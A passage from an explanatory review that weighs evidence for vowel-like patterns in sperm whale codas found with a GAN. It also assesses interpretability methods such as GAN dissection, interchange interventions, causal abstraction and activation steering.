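Beguš and colleagues argue that because the code has only a few bits, the generator must use them for properties that are critical to producing convincing codas. If whales encode information in their codas, those properties are likely to be meaningful to them. They add that the same architecture has learned words and other meaningful units from human speech, and that in the codas it picked out the number of clicks, which biologists already considered important.

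The first step is questionable because training rewards a code for being recoverable, not for being critical to realism. Recordings can differ in ways that matter little to whales, such as the animal's size, its depth or the tag's position. Any of these differences could make a code easy for the Q-network to recover.

The rediscovery of click number is also less independent than it appears. The network received no labels, but the researchers had selected the recordings by coda type, which biologists define by the number and timing of clicks. This selection made differences in click number and timing prominent in the training data.

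Tests of the argument on human speech give mixed results. Tone distinguishes words in Mandarin, yet only one of Schenck and Beguš's three networks consistently encoded it, so a property can be essential to communication without appearing in the code. To find out whether the code also picks up properties that do not matter to communication, researchers would need to test some that are known to be irrelevant. Beguš and colleagues report measuring five properties of whale codas and matched every one to a bit, so their results do not show how often the method would reject an irrelevant property, such as the level of background noise.

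### Vowel-like patterns in real codas

The two acoustic findings led to a study of the recordings themselves. In *Vowel- and Diphthong-Like Spectral Patterns in Sperm Whale Codas*, Beguš, Sprouse and colleagues (2025) analysed 1,375 codas from tagged whales. They removed the silence between clicks, which made changes in frequency easier to see and hear.

They found that some codas had one formant, or resonant frequency, below 10 kHz, at about 5,800 Hz, while others had two, at about 3,800 and 6,600 Hz. They call the first kind a-codas and the second i-codas, by analogy with human vowels, which also differ in their formants. Both kinds occurred in all ten whales that they analysed in detail, and within the same traditional coda types. They found no i-codas from three other whales, but had few recordings of them. In a smaller number of codas, the formants rose or fell from click to click, as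 they do in a diphthong such as the vowel in "ride".

The click-by-click analysis supports the division into two kinds. In 78 per cent of codas, all clicks belonged to the same kind. By a rough calculation, if each click independently had a 35 per cent chance of being i-like (about the share of i-codas), only about 12 per cent of five-click codas would have clicks all of one kind.

The researchers argue that an external cause would produce more mixing within codas. This holds for causes that vary from click to click, but a whale's depth or body position changes little during a coda of less than two seconds, so either could also produce uniform codas. The stronger evidence is that whales switched between the two kinds from one coda to the next, as a whale called Pinchy did repeatedly during a single exchange.

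Depth remains a possible confound. Its correlation with the frequency of the spectral peak was 0.59, so it statistically accounts for about a third of the variation in that frequency. The researchers expected some relation because a whale's air sacs shrink as it dives. But they report that both kinds of coda, and the rising and falling patterns, occur at various depths. One whale produced a falling coda and then a rising one during the same dive.

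### Artefacts, arousal and control

Several biologists quoted in Science News' *AI eavesdropped on whale chatter. It may have helped find something new* were unconvinced. Luke Rendell of the University of St Andrews objects that there is no evidence the whales respond to the pattern. He also points out that each click consists of several pulses, which can create ripples in a recording that are absent from the original sound. Stephanie King of the University of Bristol suggests that the pattern may reflect arousal, meaning how alert or relaxed the animal is. Denise Herzing of Florida Atlantic University thinks the pattern is worth exploring but rejects the word "vowel", because readers may infer that whales have something like human language.

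The 2025 study partly answers the objection about pulses. For the click-by-click analysis, Beguš and colleagues used sound from 2 milliseconds before each click's peak to 1.5 milliseconds after it. The second pulse came an average of 3.1 milliseconds after the first, so it was usually outside the sample. Two pulses that far apart would also produce ripples about 320 Hz apart, much closer together than the two formants of an i-coda.

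A shorter echo could still be responsible. If one copy of a sound arrives 0.35 milliseconds after another, the two produce peaks about 2,800 Hz apart, which is the distance between the two formants. In water, that delay corresponds to an extra path of about half a metre, which is possible inside a sperm whale's head. Researchers would need to rule out such an echo, although this estimate does not show that one exists.

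*How articulate are the whales*, a reanalysis posted online in 2026, proposes an echo of this kind. Its author expected the two patterns to disappear when the settings for detecting peaks were varied, but with more than half of the settings, at least 90 per cent of the peak counts stayed the same. The author concludes that the patterns are real but come from interference between a direct and a reflected sound, because no known vertebrate muscle could reshape a sound within a 5-millisecond click. Commenters replied that the whale would only have to change its anatomy between clicks or between codas. That is a good reply for most codas, whose clicks are all alike, but in mixed codas the change would have to happen within about 100 milliseconds, which the author considers possible but ambitious. Even if the patterns come from an echo, a whale might be able to control them by changing the path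 of the reflected sound.

A follow-up study, *The phonology of sperm whale coda vowels* (Beguš, Dąbkowski and colleagues, 2026), reports that a-codas are generally longer than i-codas, that i-codas come in a short and a long form, and that the baseline length differs between whales. The share of each kind also depends on the rhythm. According to National Geographic's *We’re one step closer to understanding the sperm whale ‘alphabet’*, a-codas made up half of the 1+1+3 codas and a larger share in other rhythms. The researchers argue that random by-products of clicking would not show such patterns.

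Features of the calls that varied at random would be unrelated to rhythm, but by-products of depth or arousal could still be related to it. If whales use different rhythms in different situations, anything else that varies with the situation will be related to rhythm too. The timing of whales' clicks does seem to depend on the situation. *Sperm Whales Seem to Change Their Calls When Ships Are Near* (Bassi, 2026) describes a study in which several whales clicked faster near ships and also favoured one pattern of clicks over another.

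In the follow-up study, the researchers also found that when the first or last click of a coda does not match the rest, it often matches the neighbouring coda. They compare this with how neighbouring sounds influence each other in human speech. A gradually changing physical condition would produce the same result.

Shane Gero, a biologist on the whale project, accepts that the vowel-like pattern might express an emotional state. Beguš said in Scientific American's *Sperm whales may make their own vowel sounds, similar to human language* that the researchers don't know for certain whether the vowels carry meaning. Researchers could test whether whales respond to differences in formants by playing them codas that differ only in that respect.

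### How much the vowel studies support the method

According to the 2025 paper, the network predicted the previously unknown vowel patterns, and acoustic analysis later confirmed them. Confirming a precise prediction in new recordings would be strong support, because such a prediction could easily have failed. The actual test was weaker in two respects.

The prediction from the network study was vague. It covered mean frequency and its variation within a coda, but not the presence of one formant in some codas and two in others. Many patterns would have changed the mean frequency, including a single peak that moves up and down. The researchers matched bit 0 to the vowels and bit 3 to the diphthongs after they had found those patterns in real codas. Earlier studies had reported one or two peaks that shift with depth, but in sperm whales' echolocation clicks rather than in codas.

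The vowel study also used the same collection of tag recordings, from the same years, as the network's training data. According to ScienceAlert's *Scientists found human speech like patterns in sperm whale clicks*, the 2026 follow-up also analysed codas recorded in the same place between 2014 and 2018. An artefact in those recordings could have influenced the network and then reappeared when people examined them. Beguš told Science News that his team had found the same pattern in recordings made by other laboratories with different equipment, but had not yet published that work. Analysing those other laboratories' recordings would be a much better test.

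The vowel studies establish that the variation exists in real recordings, not only in what the generator produces at extreme values. They also show that the network study was useful, since it led researchers to examine a property of codas that they had largely ignored. It is harder to judge whether researchers needed a GAN for this. Measuring the frequencies of the real codas directly might have revealed the same variation, and the network study does not compare the two methods.

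Confirming that a- and i-codas are distinct would not show that bit 0 represents the distinction. The generator might use bit 0 to shift all frequencies upwards, without switching between one formant and two. Researchers could test this by generating outputs with bit 0 set to 0 and then to 1, and counting the formants in each group. They could also give the Q-network real a- and i-codas of the same rhythm and check whether its estimate for bit 0 differs between them.

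## Looking inside the generator

A categorical code is an input to the generator. When researchers change the code and the output gains a syllable, they learn how the whole network responds but not which internal steps produce the syllable, since generators that work differently inside can respond to the code in the same way.

Two invented generators for plain and doubled words illustrate this. The first makes doubled words by copying. It computes a first consonant, a first vowel, an ending and a yes-or-no value for doubling, then produces the consonant, vowel and ending in order. If doubling is on, it also puts the same consonant and a weaker vowel in front. The second computes only a word number and the value for doubling, and uses them to look up the word in a table that has a plain and a doubled form for every number.

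Suppose the code sets the doubling value in both generators, and both produce the same word for each noise vector. With one noise vector, for example, both produce "pala" at [1,0] and "papala" at [0,1]. Counts of doubled words, average treatment effects and interpolation tests then give the same results for both generators. The generators differ only when someone changes an internal value. In the copying generator, changing the consonant from "p" to "t" turns "papala" into "tatala". The lookup generator has no single value that controls both consonants, so changing one consonant in its stored form gives "tapala".

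Beguš used the "s" words to try to distinguish copying from storage without examining the network's internals. His result has several possible explanations besides copying, so it makes sense to examine the generator's internal activity directly.

### Averaging the feature maps

Beguš and Zhou, in *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of CNNs trained on raw speech*, examined two generators that Beguš had already trained: the WaveGAN for words like "pit" and "spit", and the ciwGAN for reduplication. Each convolutional layer of these generators produces a set of feature maps, which are sequences of numbers that run from the beginning of the sound to its end. The first layer has 512 of them, too many to compare by eye, so Beguš and Zhou averaged them:

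$$\bar h_\ell(t)=\frac{1}{M_\ell}\sum_{m=1}^{M_\ell}h_{\ell,m}(t)$$

Here $h_{\ell,m}(t)$ is the value of feature map $m$ in layer $\ell$ at time $t$, after the ReLU function, and $M_\ell$ is the number of maps in that layer. This gives one curve per layer, which researchers can lay over the generated sound wave and analyse with ordinary phonetic software.

The layers differ in how much detail they can contain:

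| Convolutional layer | Feature maps | Points in time | Highest frequency | Reach of one incoming value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 512 | 64 | 31 Hz | 400 ms |
| Second | 256 | 256 | 125 Hz | 100 ms |
| Third | 128 | 1,024 | 500 Hz | 25 ms |
| Fourth | 64 | 4,096 | 2,000 Hz | 6 ms |
| Fifth (sound wave) | 1 | 16,384 | 8,000 Hz | 1.6 ms |

The last column is calculated from the network's design. Each filter is 25 values wide, so a value entering a layer can affect 25 neighbouring points of that layer's output.

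In 25 random outputs of the WaveGAN, the length of the vowel in the fourth layer's curve almost exactly matched its length in the sound wave, with an R² of 0.97. For the reduplication network, Beguš and Zhou compared 38 voiced stretches from 30 outputs. They report an R² of 0.55 for pitch and 0.82 for loudness in the fourth layer, and 0.40 and 0.72 in the third. They also report an R² of -0.38 for one formant. A squared correlation cannot be negative, so their figures are probably plain correlations. In that case, the fourth layer accounts for about 67 per cent of the variation in loudness, rather than the 82 per cent that an R² of 0.82 would normally mean.

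Beguš and Zhou traced a feature through the layers by changing one latent variable in steps and keeping the others fixed. In the WaveGAN, strongly negative values of variable 11 produce an "s". As they lowered the variable from 5 to -15, four spikes grew in the first layer's curve. In the second and third layers, the activity increasingly resembled a hiss at the start of the word, and in the fourth layer the hiss, the silence after it and the vowel were distinct. They also sorted the fourth layer's 64 feature maps into two groups by average activity, and one group was active almost only during the hiss.

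When the researchers raised the second variable of the reduplication code from 0 to 2, the first layer showed a few spikes for the two vowels, but these stood out less clearly than the spikes for "s". Later layers showed two stretches of vowel activity with a gap between them. In the illustrated example, the word was "daji" when the variable was 0, "dadaj" at 0.625 and "tataja" at 1. Both consonants changed from "d" to "t" together, as copying would require, but the same change would occur if the generator looked up stored words and switched to another one.

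These results extend the evidence for control from the output to the intermediate layers. The feature maps that respond to the hiss are also some evidence of encoding. But Beguš and Zhou changed only the inputs, so they did not test whether the activity in a given layer affects the output. Extreme values can also have strong effects whatever a variable represents. Comparing the four spikes with the same curves for variables unrelated to "s" would show whether the spikes are unusual.

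The later layers can provide little evidence about copying. According to the table, one value in the first layer's output can affect at most about 130 milliseconds of the finished sound, and one in the second layer's output about 33. Matching consonants in neighbouring syllables are often more than 130 milliseconds apart, so the network has probably made them match by the end of the first convolutional layer. Two vowels in the third and fourth layers are an early form of the doubled word, and both of the invented generators would produce them.

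### Switching units off and on

Researchers have to change a generator's internal activity to find out what it causes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) did this in *GAN Dissection* with image generators trained on photographs of scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. They call each feature map a unit, and the layer they focused on has 512 units.

Their method begins by looking for units that match objects. An image-recognition network labels each pixel of the generated images, for example as "tree" or "table". For unit $u$ and object class $c$, the researchers then compare the area $A_u$ where the unit's activity exceeds a threshold with the area $S_c$ labelled as the object:

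$$\text{IoU}_{u,c}=\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|A_u\cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}\,|A_u\cup S_c|}$$

The score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two areas always coincide and 0 if they never overlap. One unit in a dining-room generator reached 0.34 for tables, although the tables differed in colour, material and viewpoint. It was one of 31 units in its layer that matched tables or parts of tables.

Such a match is only a correlation, so Bau and colleagues then forced sets of units off and on. They switched a set $U$ off by setting its activity to zero, and on by setting it to the average activity the units have where the object is present. They then measured the average causal effect, which is the average treatment effect of forcing the units on instead of off, with the outcome being how much of the object appears in the image, adjusted for how common the object is.

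More than $10^{35}$ sets of 20 units are possible, so nobody can try them all. Bau and colleagues instead gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to maximise the effect, and kept the 20 units with the largest weights.

When Bau and colleagues switched off 20 units, most of the people, curtains or windows disappeared from generated conference rooms, depending on which units they chose. Tables and chairs became smaller or fewer but rarely disappeared. Windows were much harder to remove from bedrooms than from conference rooms. The researchers suggest that a generator can omit an object only if the training photographs sometimes lack it, but they did not test this.

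When Bau and colleagues instead switched on the same 20 "door" units at a single point in pictures of churches, doors appeared on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. Each door suited its building in size, material and angle. No door appeared in the sky or on a tree. The researchers followed the change through the later layers and found that it grew until the twelfth layer and had more effect near buildings than near trees and sky. They say they cannot yet explain how the later layers suppress a door in the sky.

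The researchers also used the method to improve the generated images. In about ten minutes, they identified 20 units that were active in visibly distorted parts of images. Switching these off improved the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated images differ from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. People judged the repaired images more realistic than the originals in 72.4 per cent of comparisons.

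*GAN Dissection* supports the claim that internal units control the output. It also gives good evidence that units encode some objects, since removing the "tree" units reduced the trees and left the buildings in place. However, a unit's label can be wrong. People who looked at the 20 images that most strongly activated one unit called it a "sofa" unit, but across 1,000 images it responded mostly to ceilings. The door experiment partly explains the mechanism. It shows that one stage signals a door and later stages respond to the surroundings, but it doesn't show what procedure those later stages follow.

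Researchers could apply the same method to reduplication by labelling stretches of sound instead of pixels. If switching off a few units turned "papala" into "pala" and left plain words unchanged, those units would control the extra syllable. Both invented generators could pass this test, because a lookup generator also needs some activity that selects the doubled form.

### Swapping activity between two outputs

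Zero and a fixed average may be unusual values for a unit in a particular image. Besserve, Mehrjou and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactuals uncover the modular structure of deep generative models*, avoid this by generating two images with the same generator and copying the activity of some feature maps from the second run into the first. The remaining layers then produce a hybrid of the two images.

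Besserve and colleagues distinguish control through a generator's latent inputs from control through its internal variables, and they have a theoretical reason for studying internal variables. A generator's latent variables are statistically independent, but many features of real images, such as skin and hair colour, are not. Separate latent variables therefore cannot represent such features without misrepresenting how often they occur together. Internal variables can depend on one another because they all receive the same inputs, yet a researcher may be able to change one group without disturbing the rest. Besserve and colleagues also cite, as one reason to study internal variables, the theorem that unlabelled data alone cannot guarantee disentangled latent variables.

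They define a group of internal variables as a module if every combination of its possible values with the possible values of the remaining variables could occur in the unmodified network. Swapping a module's values for other possible ones therefore produces an image that the unmodified network could also have made. They also warn that setting a unit to a large value may saturate the units after it. Extreme code values carry the same risk in Beguš's experiments.

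To find modules without labels, they swap one feature map at a time and average the absolute change in each pixel over many pairs of images:

$$\text{IM}(m)=\mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\big|\,G(z_1;\,h_m\leftarrow h_m(z_2))-G(z_1)\,\big|$$

An influence map for each feature map $m$ shows where in the picture that feature map has an effect. The researchers then group feature maps with similar influence maps. In a variational autoencoder trained on celebrity photographs, three groups corresponded to the background, the face and the hair. When they repeated the grouping on overlapping parts of the data, more than 90 per cent of the feature maps received the same label. With four groups, the agreement fell considerably.

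Swapping the face group transferred one person's facial features to another but kept the second person's hair. The method also worked on three GANs, though two of them needed swaps in two successive layers. With BigGAN, which can generate many kinds of object, Besserve and colleagues made a teddy bear in a tree by combining a teddy bear with a koala.

This is evidence of control by internal modules and, more tentatively, of encoding. The grouping depends on which part of the image each feature map affects, so it will separate hair from faces partly because they are in different places. Two features in the same place, such as the shape and colour of an eye, might end up in one group. The researchers also named the groups by looking at the results, without specifying beforehand what the network computes, so no swap could have contradicted them.

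### What a claim about mechanism requires

Swaps become a test of mechanism when a theory predicts their results. Such a test needs

1. an algorithm that computes named intermediate values,
2. a mapping that assigns these values to activity inside the network, and
3. swaps of that activity that produce the outputs predicted by the algorithm.

If all swaps give the predicted outputs, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe the usual procedure. The researcher selects a base input and a source input, runs the network on the source, and records the activity $h$ that supposedly represents the intermediate value $v$. The researcher then runs the network on the base input with this recorded activity in place of its own. The algorithm undergoes the same change, and the researcher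 compares the two answers. The share of matching answers is the interchange intervention accuracy:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\,G(b_i;\,h\leftarrow h(s_i))=A(b_i;\,v\leftarrow v(s_i))\,\big]$$

Here $b_i$ and $s_i$ are the base and source inputs, $G$ is the network's output, $A$ is the algorithm's output, and the bracket equals 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

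An intermediate value can be spread across many units instead of having its own. The most common version of the test therefore rotates the layer's activity, so that each new coordinate is a weighted sum of many units, and then swaps a few of these coordinates. A program adjusts the rotation until the outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, and researchers measure the accuracy on new inputs.

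### A test for syllable copying

The following test for the reduplication network is a proposal, not a published experiment. The algorithm is that of the invented copying generator: it computes a consonant, a vowel, an ending and a value for doubling, and uses the consonant twice if doubling is on. All code and noise variables stay within their training ranges. The base output is "papala":

| Source | Value taken from the source | Copying predicts | With stored word pairs |
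|---|---|---|---|
| daji | doubling | pala | pala |
| daji | first consonant | dadala | no separate consonant to swap; a new word number gives "dadaji" |
| siji | first consonant | sasala | no doubled form learned in training |

Swapping the doubling value cannot distinguish the two generators. Swapping the consonant is more informative. The source "daji" contains only one "d", so a second "d" in the output cannot be copied directly from it, and the generator must use the swapped value in two places. However, a network that had stored a doubled beginning for each consonant could still produce "dadala". The source "siji" therefore matters most, because training never included a doubled "s" word. Unlike Beguš's test, this one would not need extreme values.

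Researchers would have to make the swap early in the network, in a combination of noise variables or in the grid of 16 time steps that precedes the first convolutional layer. Later values mostly affect only one of the two consonants, so swapping those values could produce "dapala" even in a generator that copies. That result would not be evidence against copying.

The test would also need an automatic consonant recogniser, since finding a good rotation takes thousands of swaps. As a control, researchers could train a second generator on words such as "patala", whose first two consonants are chosen independently, so that there is no copying rule to learn. If the same search found a "copying" value in that generator with similar accuracy, the mapping would be flexible enough to produce the result by itself.

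### Several explanations that pass the same test

Even a perfect score may not identify a unique mechanism. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks so small that a computer could examine a huge number of candidate explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three units and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways. For example, it can check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it can check separately for each input being true alone.

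The researchers first removed parts of the network and found 85 smaller networks, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, each circuit allowed about 536 different assignments of logical operations to its units, all consistent with the units' activity, for a total of some 45,500 explanations. The researchers then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for parts of the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They tested each match by replacing a part's activity with its activity on another input and checking whether the output was the one the algorithm would give after the same swap. They found 159 mappings between algorithm and network with perfect accuracy on this test (interchange intervention accuracy), including some for each algorithm.

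The median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the hidden layers grew from two to five units. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding more than about four operations did not reduce it further. The researchers also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

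Some of the conflicts in these counts matter more than others. Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, but both can be right if the network performs the same calculation in two places. A more troubling conflict arises when different algorithms pass the same causal test perfectly, as they sometimes can. It is unknown whether this happens as often in a speech generator. The generator is far larger than the XOR network, but it also has to produce many different words, which may rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are toys, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should demonstrate that it does.

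Sutter and colleagues found a different weakness. They proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, under certain conditions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. The main condition is that each layer preserves all information about the input. A sufficiently complicated mapping can then compute the algorithm's intermediate value from that information and translate a swapped value into activity that produces the required answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the mapping performs.

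Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice, using a family of language models called Pythia. In one task, the models had to complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something. The researchers compared linear mappings, such as rotations, with complicated non-linear ones. The non-linear mappings reached perfect accuracy even on models with random weights, which had learned nothing. With linear mappings, only the fully trained model came close to perfect accuracy.

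In another task, a small network classified whether two pairs of items had the same relation, meaning that the items matched in both pairs or differed in both. Linear mappings located the comparisons within each pair in the first two layers, but much less well in the third. With non-linear mappings, this difference between layers disappeared. A conclusion about where a network stores a value can therefore depend on the kind of mapping the researcher allows.

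Restricting the test to linear mappings makes it harder to pass by accident, but assumes that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks sometimes do not, and call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma. Their theorem does not mean that every search will succeed. For an algorithm that simply passes on the first item, even the non-linear mappings stayed near 50 per cent, apparently because they were still too simple. The theorem also concerns networks that choose between fixed answers, so it does not directly cover a generator that produces sound, but the same danger applies. For syllable copying, it would be sensible to specify a linear mapping in advance and to run the control with unmatched consonants.

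### Steering without an explanation

It is also possible to control a network without knowing how it works inside. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for steering language models, which means making them produce text with a chosen property. Each method was used to make two of Google's Gemma 2 models write about a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the instruction and how fluent it was. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these three scores, which is 0 if any of them is 0.

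Some of the methods add a vector to the model's internal activity. A simple one, difference-in-means, averages the activity $h$ over texts with the concept and over texts without it, and adds a multiple of the difference:

$$h\leftarrow h+\alpha\,(\bar h_{\text{with}}-\bar h_{\text{without}})$$

Changing a categorical code is almost the same operation as adding a steering vector to a language model's activations. Changing the reduplication code from [1,0] to [0,1] changes the sums in the generator's first layer by a fixed grid of numbers, the second code variable's weights minus the first's. Larger code values correspond to a larger $\alpha$, the number that multiplies the steering vector. One difference is that training links the generator's code to its output, whereas researchers compute a steering vector for a language model that is already trained.

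In *AxBench*, Wu and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which many researchers had hoped would reveal the concepts a language model uses. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set, and another language model then describes each feature in words. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered the models best, followed by fine-tuning (further training). Methods such as difference-in-means were best at detecting a concept in a text. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

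Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this result. When they used labelled examples to select and describe the features, steering with sparse autoencoders worked almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute. The earlier failure may therefore have come partly from poor descriptions of the features rather than from the features themselves.

Success at steering a model is a poor guide to how well researchers understand it. The most effective method in *AxBench* was prompting, which requires no knowledge of the model's internals. Conversely, a feature may steer badly because someone has described it wrongly. Similarly, the counts of doubled words show that the code is an effective control, but they don't show how the generator doubles a syllable.

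### Whether control amounts to understanding

Beguš and Zhou go further, arguing that the generator has learned to use its latent space as a discrete representation of linguistic units, because individual latent variables can produce such a unit at nearly categorical rates. They cite a network that Beguš trained on words with and without a prefix such as "om-". Regression identified one latent variable associated with the prefix. With that variable set to -4.5, all outputs had the prefix, and at 4.5, 99 per cent lacked it.

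The argument for this view is reasonable. In linguistics, a symbol is discrete, affects what a speaker produces, and combines with many different words. The reduplication code is discrete in training, changes the output, and can add a syllable to words with different consonants. The prefix example is especially relevant because nobody designed that variable as a switch. If a network trained without labels comes to use one number to control a prefix, it has learned a distinction that linguists also make.

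On a stricter view, control is a relation between a network's inputs and its outputs. Besserve and colleagues similarly say that models with disentangled latent variables are not necessarily mechanistic, because it may be impossible to assign a property of the image to a particular part of the network. The features that make the code look like a symbol can also have other explanations. The code is discrete because Beguš gave it only two settings, and it affects the output because the training loss rewards the generator for making the code recoverable from the output. Neither explanation applies to the prefix variable, but the values -4.5 and 4.5 lie far outside its training range. Between these values, the outputs shifted gradually from one form to the other, which one would not expect of a discrete representation.

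The stricter view can demand too much, however. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control what a system does. Their example is a dispute about interchange interventions. Critics objected that a swap can activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, and so misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, in part, that the resulting explanation still predicts the model's behaviour and lets people change it. *GAN Dissection* gives a practical case, in which researchers repaired distorted images without knowing how the distortions arose.

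Another advantage of predictive control is that researchers can measure it. At the training values, someone who always guessed "plain" for the reduplication network's outputs would be right 59 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for someone who knew the code and what it does. At code values of 5, knowing the code raises accuracy from about 56 to 93 per cent. These gains in understanding are modest but real, and other researchers can check them with new noise vectors.

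The pragmatic standard also gives a reason to look for a mechanism. A researcher who knows only the code's effect cannot predict whether the generator would double a consonant that was never doubled in the training data, or what would happen if someone changed the consonant halfway through the network. An account of how the generator copies gives a definite prediction in both cases. If the swap from "siji" produced "sasala" at ordinary values, that would be a result researchers could predict from the account but not from the counts of doubled words.
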